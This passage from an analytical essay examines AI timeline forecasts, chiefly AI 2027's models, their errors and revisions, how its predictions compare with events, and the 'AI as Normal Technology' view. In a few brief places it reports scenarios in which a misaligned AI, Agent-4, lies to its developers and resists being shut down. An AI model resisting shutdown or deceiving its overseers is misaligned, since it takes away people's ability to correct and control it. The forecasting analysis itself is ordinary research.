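| 16 | 8 working years | 72 months | 37 months |
| 20 | 130 working years | 90 months | 40 months |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 135 months | 43 months |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

When doubling times shrink, the level of capability required has little effect on the arrival date. Lifland requires a time horizon of ten years and Jurkovic one of a month and a half, and the simulated AI reaches these less than eight months apart, compared with more than two years apart when the doubling time is constant. The starting point also matters surprisingly little. When someone reran the simulation with an initial time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

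The date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, for which Lifland and Jurkovic gave no source or uncertainty range. The curve would reach infinity after 90 months, in September 2032, if each doubling took 5% less time, and after 30 months, in September 2027, if each took 15% less. The team publicised a graph whose caption gave the figure as 15%, and Lifland later confirmed that the graph did not come from the model.

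Growth on the supposedly exponential curve also accelerated, because step 6 applied to every curve. When titotal ran that step backwards, it implied that AI research had sped up by about two-thirds since 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. The team had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. METR's graph had only 11 data points, too few to determine the shape of the curve. Two curves that titotal fitted to those points matched them about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

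Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors, agreed that the graph was misleading, and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. But they still argued that later doublings should be easier, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also argued that nobody has data on every factor that matters, and that leaving out the unmeasured ones doesn't make a model more objective. By then Lifland had revised the model, moving its medians to 2029 and 2030, with roughly a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

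Some acceleration is plausible, and a forecast without any judgement would just assume that METR's trend continues unchanged. But titotal was right that the model made the result look much better supported than it was. Lifland conceded that so many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust the model. In July 2025 he moved his own AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to it. The team later found another bug, in the formula for how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In one example, the formula gave a speed-up of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, when it should have given 1.87. The bug alone had brought the median forward by about nine months.

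### From coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) present a second model, which covers takeoff. They assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and divide the remaining progress into three gaps. For each gap, they estimate how long people would need to cross it without help from AI or extra computing power for training. They then divide each estimate by how much AI speeds up the research. This speedup grows as the AI improves, so they interpolate between its values at the start and end of the gap.

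| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% range) | Human time to next milestone | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

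The superhuman AI researcher can do the job of the best human researcher, but faster, and can run as many copies. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the superintelligent AI researcher and the company's best human researcher is twice the gap between that person and the median researcher there.

Take the first gap, from coder to researcher. People would need about four years to cross it, and the speed-up rises from 5 to 25. At a constant 5, four years of work would take 0.8 years, and at a constant 25 it would take 0.16. If the speed-up grows exponentially over the course of the work, the answer is

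4 / ln(25/5) × (1/5 − 1/25) ≈ 0.4 years,

or nearly five months. The first year's worth of human work takes about two months and the fourth only 18 days. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which brings their median down to 0.3 years. The same formula gives 0.3 years for the second gap and 0.16 for the third. In this way the model fits 118 years of human research into about a year.

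The arithmetic is sound, so the result depends on the two inputs. The four years come from imagining what the coder might still lack. People might take two years if it only needs new training exercises, or five if it needs a scientific advance. For the speed-up of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways that abundant coding labour would help, such as catching bugs before an experiment wastes computing time, and multiplied their effects to get 5.8. They rounded this down to 5 and called it "just a guess".

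When they used the same method for the superhuman researcher, they got a speed-up of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They chose 25 instead, which was close to the results of two other methods that relied partly on surveys. In one of these, researchers who think 30 times as fast make progress only 7 times as fast, because their experiments still need computing power. A much larger workforce multiplies this by 3, and making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5, a figure that came from asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They then halved the product because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which gave about 26. These are reasonable ways to arrive at a guess, but if the true speed-ups were half as large, every gap would take twice as long to cross.

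Thorstad, among others, objects that the slowest part of research limits the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double progress even if each experiment took as long as before. This is right, but it makes the forecast depend on how much better than the best human an AI can become at choosing experiments. They also assume high returns to research. In their model, each doubling of total research effort doubles the value of the AI's labour about four times. Tom Davidson, whose work they build on, had estimated two doublings, and later 1.2. Any figure above one makes progress accelerate, but it accelerates much less at 1.2 than at four.

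The ranges in the table show how uncertain the model's estimates are. In the model, even if the superhuman coder arrives on schedule, there is more than a 10% chance that superintelligence comes after 2100 if nobody adds computing power. FutureSearch's forecasters expected the first gap to take about half a year and the second about a year, so they also thought takeoff could be fast, though slower than in the scenario.

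### The replacement model of December 2025

At the end of 2025, the team replaced both models with a single three-stage simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the first stage, AI takes over all coding. In the second, it matches the best researchers in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself without human help. The first stage still depends mainly on METR's trend, and Lifland's central settings still make each doubling faster than the last, but users can choose a constant rate. When Kokotajlo tried a constant rate with his own settings, the projected date for automated coding moved from 2029 to 2034.

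With Lifland's central settings, the old time-horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings sped up. The new model puts it in December 2031. About two of those five years come from the new model's lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though improvements get harder to find. Thorstad had made the same criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds another year, as does recognising that researchers need computing power for experiments. Updated estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow, account for the rest.

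The team says that these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. The team deserves credit for publishing this, but it means that readers in April 2025 couldn't have known from the model's output how far the date might move once someone checked the assumptions. The team revised its forecasts again in 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that events have been moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

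The new model also predicts a slower takeoff. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improved, although coding and extra computing power still speed up progress. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. Lifland thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it leaves out AI's effect on chipmaking and the wider economy. He put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%.

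### Which parts of the story the models support

The scenario's prediction of automated coding in 2027 has the best support. It follows from a measured trend and a defensible, though optimistic, set of assumptions, and FutureSearch's range included 2027, though its median was 2033. The prediction that superintelligence would follow within a year has less support, because it depends on small surveys and on guesses about AIs that did not yet exist. Such a fast takeoff was a serious possibility, but a slower one is more likely according to the team's later model.

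The models cover almost none of the politics. They don't give a probability that China steals Agent-2, that someone leaks the evidence of lying, or that the committee votes one way or the other. Other supplements cover security and the goals AIs might develop. They make a theft or a misaligned AI believable, but don't show that either would happen in the month given in the scenario. Some details are included only to make the story specific. In late 2026, for example, the Pentagon hires OpenBrain through a particular kind of contract, and the writers note that they are "not at all confident" it is the most likely arrangement.

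Kokotajlo and colleagues compared writing the scenario to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They warned that their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, just before the story's most dramatic events. In December 2025 Kokotajlo still expected roughly the same sequence of events, but a year or two later than in the scenario. He no longer thought any one company would have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in the story.

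AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a new scenario that makes two changes to AI 2027. Two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4, the misaligned AI, resists being shut down. Neither change requires different forecasts of what AI can do. But with rivals that close, a committee at one company could no longer slow the race by itself, so the vote that separates the two endings of AI 2027 would matter much less.

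## How What 2026 Looks Like and AI 2027 compare with events

Daniel Kokotajlo published What 2026 Looks Like, his first AI scenario with specific dates, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. AI 2027 was his second. People can now check large parts of both against what happened.

### The story of 2021

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He observed that most storytellers instead start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. At several points he could think of nothing plausible, so he wrote the least implausible event he could find. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

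In *What 2026 Looks Like*, companies turn large models into chatbots in 2022, and people pay for them even though they are erratic, because they are fun. The hype is "insane" by 2023. In 2024 the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs, and nobody trains a model much bigger than the previous year's. By 2025 developers focus less on model size and more on letting models run longer before they answer, which is roughly what today's reasoning models do. In 2026 AI assistants finally do paid work well and the stock market booms, but world economic growth has not changed.

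*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the 35 predictions its author found in the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

One of the most impressive hits was Kokotajlo's prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ operations. A reader pointed out that xAI trained Grok-2 that year with about 3×10²⁵. The worst misses were also in the 2024 section. In the story, the hype fades because chatbots have run out of new users, and the chip shortage eases because companies have built many new factories. In fact, only seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips.

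The grader thought the technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones, and that AI had turned out more capable than in the story. In the 2026 section, the internet has split into territories with their own censorship, and Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" version with its own email and payments. Kokotajlo conceded that this "totally didn't happen", though he pointed to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's Truth Social as steps in that direction.

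These grades are rough because the grader spent only about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and had to decide which sentences counted as predictions. An AI model given the same text found two predictions the grader had missed. But 19 clear hits out of 35 is a good result for a text its author offered as only one way things might go.

### One good story among an unknown number

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* for AI Impacts' *Vignettes Workshop*, where participants each wrote a future history and then criticised one another's. AI Impacts was collecting such stories for its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). Its accuracy is harder to judge because it was one of several stories and is the one people still talk about. Suppose any such story has a 5% chance of matching events this well by luck alone. If a story chosen in advance did so, that would be quite good evidence of skill.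 But if 20 people write stories, the chance that at least one matches this well by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and readers will remember that one. To correct for this, someone would have to find the other stories of the time and grade them too.

Kokotajlo anticipated the opposite complaint and challenged anyone who later held the story's errors against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate one that they had written in 2021. That is a fair reply to critics, but it doesn't show how much of the story's success was luck. Luck is probably not the main explanation, because few people had attempted anything so detailed. Kokotajlo quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wished someone would write a year-by-year trajectory and said he couldn't write one himself except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

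The story also stops before the stage people disagree about most. Kokotajlo later said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he had imagined a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He wanted this on the record because he suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years away had found the published part about right. If so, the accuracy of that part can't show whether he or those readers were right about what comes next.

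AI 2027 avoids both problems, because many people had singled it out before anyone knew how it would turn out, and it continues through the takeoff. It is also a harder test. When Thane (2025), a reader, asked Kokotajlo which story was more speculative, he chose AI 2027. What 2026 Looks Like had predicted fairly ordinary growth in AI's abilities, while AI 2027 predicts the same for about two years and "then the intelligence explosion starts and things go wild".

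### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario described.

In AI 2027, leading companies are worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, so its valuation rose at about a third of the scenario's pace. Its annualized revenue, meaning its latest month's revenue times twelve, slightly exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion by the end of the year against a predicted $18 billion.

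AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. The time horizon of coding AI grew at 1.04 times the scenario's pace if that pace is taken from a central run of the original timelines model. The same measurements show growth at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the team had publicised by mistake.

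Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, was far behind the scenario's predictions. The writers now believed their initial estimate had been too high, so their figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as the one they had originally given for the scenario's beginning. The evidence on uplift was thin and inconsistent. A randomized trial by METR found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported that AI made their coding a median of two times faster.

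The headline figure of 65% depends on how the writers combined these measures. Averaging within categories and then across them gave between 58% and 66%. Giving every prediction equal weight gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The writers preferred the lower figure because they are more uncertain about what abilities computing power will produce than about how much of it companies will have. That is a sensible reason, and their choice made the scenario look less accurate. But since the result can range from 58% to 84% depending on the method, the 65% is not a precise measurement.

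The writers had expected a pace below 100%. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". At 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder it placed in March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028. Eli Lifland's median at publication was 2030, and the outside forecasters at FutureSearch had said 2033. If that pace had continued, the scenario's date would have been too early, but closer than either forecast.

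Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions were on schedule. As it predicted, AI agents appeared in mid-2025 but struggled to get widespread usage, and coding agents took off. But the fictional company OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months, while the writers estimate the real lead at zero to two months. The difference matters because OpenBrain's lead is what makes slowing down an option in the story. The writers also graded their own predictions, and vague wording sometimes left them room for interpretation. One reader commented that AI 2027 describes companies updating their models "frequently" without specifying how often.

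By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise may have come from dropping predictions whose dates had passed. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, among which SWE-bench had been one of the weakest results. The biggest numerical error was now in the prediction about public concern over AI, which had not risen in the survey the writers had chosen to measure it. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different one, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but a forecaster who can change the measure after seeing the result can make almost any prediction look correct.

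The writers called the early-2026 section, on automated coding, "very on-point" and the mid-2026 section more of a miss. By August 2026 they had seen no sign of the story's national AI project in China. But the figures in the same section held up well. China's best models were about seven months behind the American ones, compared with six in the story, and the story's figure of 12% for China's share of computing power still seemed reasonable.

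### What the pace multiplier assumes

Kokotajlo writes a detailed trajectory, later checks whether events are roughly on track, and then speeds up or slows down the rest of the story to match. If the scenario puts an event t months after April 2025 and real events move at p times the scenario's pace, the event should come t/p months after that date. The table applies this adjustment to the scenario's takeoff, which runs through 2027.

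| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |

In February the writers adjusted the 65% result because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years. This moved the projected takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

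The method assumes that the scenario has the right stages in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. If that were true, every measure would give about the same pace. In February, the measures ranged from a fifth or less of the scenario's pace for SWE-bench scores and uplift to more than the scenario's pace for revenue.

There is also some evidence that stages are arriving out of order. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside scorecard, counts 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and the rest as still emerging or too early to test. Its author mainly observes that risks have been arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws on its own. AI 2027 gives this ability to Agent-2 in early 2027, so it came about a year early. If a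 government sees dangerous hacking before AI has automated research, it may step in sooner than the one in the story, which would change what happens in the later stages as well as when they happen.

A multiplier makes least sense for decisions. If China's government has not merged its AI companies, it may do so next year or never, and neither possibility can be described as moving at 75% speed. The method also assumes a steady pace, but in an intelligence explosion progress speeds itself up.

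In August Kokotajlo used the multiplier to check his other methods. A pace of 75% implied automated coding in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% implied early 2028. He moved his own forecast one month earlier as a result, an adjustment that seems about the right size given the problems above.

### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The writers' own forecasts have changed much more than their grades for the scenario. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. After that, the forecast dates began to move earlier.

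| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a later milestone, so the final change is bigger than it looks. That milestone is when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

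*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April change. METR had improved its set of tasks, and new models were continuing the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based on how much Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on the trend.

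One problem with time horizons is that nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So in August the team added methods based on company revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

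The weak point in Kokotajlo's calculation is the starting speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimated their own at about 4 times in April 2026, while METR found between 1.04 and 1.2 times in a study and warned that this was probably too low. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting speed-up of 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and 1.2 pushes it back to May 2029.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

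Good forecasters revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, and people who only wanted to defend their story would not have pushed their dates back in 2025. But four sets of dates in a year make the forecasts hard to score, because one set is likely to end up close to the truth. A good test of these forecasters would use one version, chosen now, and score its ranges as well as its dates. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

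### METR's estimate and a surprise of under 4%

The November change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, one of their main pieces of evidence was a graph of test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three internal ones better than anything the public had seen. Around October 2025 the line became about twice as steep. METR estimated a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself.

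Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Roughly, if progress is 1.9 times its old speed and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds 0.72 to the original speed of 1. They calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. In February, uplift had been one of the measures on which the scenario looked worst.

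Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, their August model gave a probability of less than 4% that progress would be sped up this much by November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, the model clearly failed in less than three months, by underestimating how soon progress would speed up.

METR's estimate may also be too high. Suppose someone had fully trusted the 4%, and thought METR ten times as likely to report such a result if the acceleration was real as if it was not. That person should have raised the probability to about 29%. Being confident that the acceleration is real requires either much stronger evidence or an independent reason to distrust the model. Lifland and colleagues could reasonably claim to have such a reason, since earlier versions of their model had contained serious errors. But their attempt to explain what went wrong this time was, by their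 own account, highly preliminary.

They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. The median was February 2027 when they kept only the runs of the August model that matched METR's central estimate of 1.7. This method treats that estimate as exact and relies on a small, extreme subset of runs from a model that had just failed. Their simpler extrapolations are more persuasive because they depend less on the model. One, which continues the recent trend in research taste, gave July or September 2027. Another, based on how much faster staff say AI makes them, gave mid-2028. All the writers concluded that the milestone would probably come in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

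Much of the dispute about the report is over the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, saying it could help competitors. METR ruled out more computing power for training as the main cause of the speed-up, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If AI had caused only 40% of the speed-up, its contribution would fall from 1.7 times to about 1.4 times, which is much less at odds with the August model's predictions.

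Tadepalli has a more basic objection, which would hold even if METR is exactly right. The report strongly supports the scenario's step in which AI automates AI research, but people who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that step. They argue that a lack of data from other kinds of work will then slow AI down, and the report provides no evidence about that later stage.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the report seriously but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that the findings matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said publicly, and that anyone who made a large revision because of them had probably been wrong before.

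### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Later in November the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared the forecasts with data from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google had published how often their models completed tasks of various lengths set by their own staff. Google's models completed 80% of tasks about nine minutes long, and OpenAI's completed 80% of tasks about 16 minutes long. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, about 41 and 33 times as long. Naam calculates that AI 2027 overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

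Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a skilled person needs, but that person may be new to the problem, and a company's own researcher might finish in as little as a tenth of the time. That could account for a factor of ten, leaving another factor of three or four. The rest probably comes from differences between benchmark tasks and real requests. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite answer because a computer must be able to mark them. A researcher's request may be ambiguous or impossible, or the AI's tools may break. These problems make an 80% success rate very hard to reach. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, the AI must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's published figure to allow for this, and the result was still only 16 minutes.

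Naam's most important finding is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real task length rose much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark trend or AI 2027 would imply. This finding rests on a few months of data from one company, so it could easily change. A constant gap would delay the forecasts without refuting them. A hundredfold difference is about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each.

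Naam's figures and METR's estimate can both be right. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while Naam looked at how long a task OpenAI's and Google's models can reliably finish alone. A researcher who hands an AI hundreds of short tasks and checks the results can work much faster, even if the AI can rarely finish a whole day's work unaided. METR's doubling also applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind on which Naam thinks benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. METR's evidence bears more directly on whether AI is already speeding up research. But a Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without human colleagues, and on whether AI can do that, Naam's data deserve more weight than Lifland and colleagues gave any figure of this kind in their headline forecasts.

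### Forecasts with a condition attached

In August 2026 the team also decided that its forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI progresses "as fast as is technically feasible". Until then it was unclear whether the dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. The published notes implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not.

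The forecast assumes that no one slows AI development, on the grounds that this makes it more informative. That is true for a government deciding whether to intervene, because it needs to know what happens if it does nothing. But the assumption also makes the forecast harder to score. If an Automated Coder arrives by November 2027, Kokotajlo's August median will look good whether or not anyone slowed down. If it doesn't arrive, and a government has imposed licensing or a company has delayed a model for safety tests, he can fairly reply that his assumption didn't hold.

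The condition is also vague, since no company ever goes as fast as it technically could. The November update uses a looser condition, that there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown", but doesn't define "substantial". In the same post, the writers call for an industry-wide pause, which would make their forecast untestable if it happened.

The team could fix most of this problem by also estimating the probability that the condition holds. If Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance of no deliberate slowdown by November 2027, his 50% conditional forecast would imply an overall chance of at least 35% of an Automated Coder by then, and people could score that figure.

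### Forecasters who wrote no story

How well AI 2027 did depends partly on how other forecasters did over the same period. AI Digest ran a forecasting survey around the start of 2025 that 421 people answered, and Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with the AI Futures Project. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

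| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
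| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

AI 2027 and the survey both overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. AI 2027's revenue forecast was off by about a tenth, while the survey's was off by almost half. The comparison is not quite fair, because AI 2027 came out some months later, covered only one company, and started from a more recent figure.

The survey also asked for some probabilities, which the scenario mostly lacks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but they show that a record can look worse once it includes probabilities.

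In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) scored the forecasts of a wider group over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but were still too slow. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September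 2026.

Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. His main evidence is the 70% to 90% pace, which comes from the scenario's own writers. His revenue comparison is more independent. The scenario, which critics had called wildly aggressive, has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

It is much less clear that writing a story helped. The scenario's writers already expected faster progress than most forecasters, and would probably have given higher numbers even in a plain list of forecasts. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, at least on FrontierMath, but were no more accurate overall. AI 2027 has done best on quantities such as revenue and computing power, which a forecaster can project from past trends without a story. China's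 national project and OpenBrain's long lead were among the parts that did need a story, and neither has matched events so far.

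## AI as Normal Technology: stages of invention and adoption

Two weeks after AI 2027 came out, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which describes very different stages. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and to take decades to do so. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, as they have with earlier powerful technologies, and not a new kind of being. Most of their stages come after someone has built a capable system.

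### Four stages and their speed limits

Kapoor and Narayanan use "invention" for the development of new AI methods and "innovation" for the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process through which use grows, and it may require new laws, norms and ways of organizing work. Narayanan arranges these into four stages in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

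| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much users gain | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
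| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

"AI as Normal Technology" relies less on the limit on how fast methods improve than on the other limits it describes. It notes that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but doubts that new ideas replace old ones any faster, since the field neglected neural networks for decades. Its main argument is meant to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

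"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates the limit on how quickly products can improve by comparing AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, surpassed every human at chess within hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving allows more realistic testing, which provides better data. This process took more than two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could expand testing only a little each round. In ordinary offices, much of what an AI would need to learn is in people's heads and not written down.

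Safety concerns also slow adoption. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which helps identify cases in old records but is no use as a warning. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

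People may adopt AI quickly without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If it made each of those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity would rise by about 0.1% to 0.9%, which matches the estimate that Kapoor and Narayanan cite.

### Forty years of electric factories

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its main historical example. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric power had little effect on productivity statistics until about 1920, nearly 40 years later. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Companies in each industry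 had to work out these changes by trial and error.

Steam and computing followed a similar pattern. According to IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it at first made up only a small share of the economy. Computing required firms to reorganize their administration.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND in April 2026, accept that factories took two to four decades to benefit from electricity, but argue that businesses might benefit from AI sooner. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment.

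Kapoor and Narayanan answer the point about distribution in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They point out that the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users were too short for anyone to have reorganized their work, and that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

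The objection that AI could help with its own deployment is harder to answer. A capable AI could rewrite a company's software, draft its procedures and train its staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. The history of electricity therefore gives good reason to expect a delay between a working invention and its economic effects, but not necessarily one of 40 years.

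### How the choice of stages affects the dates

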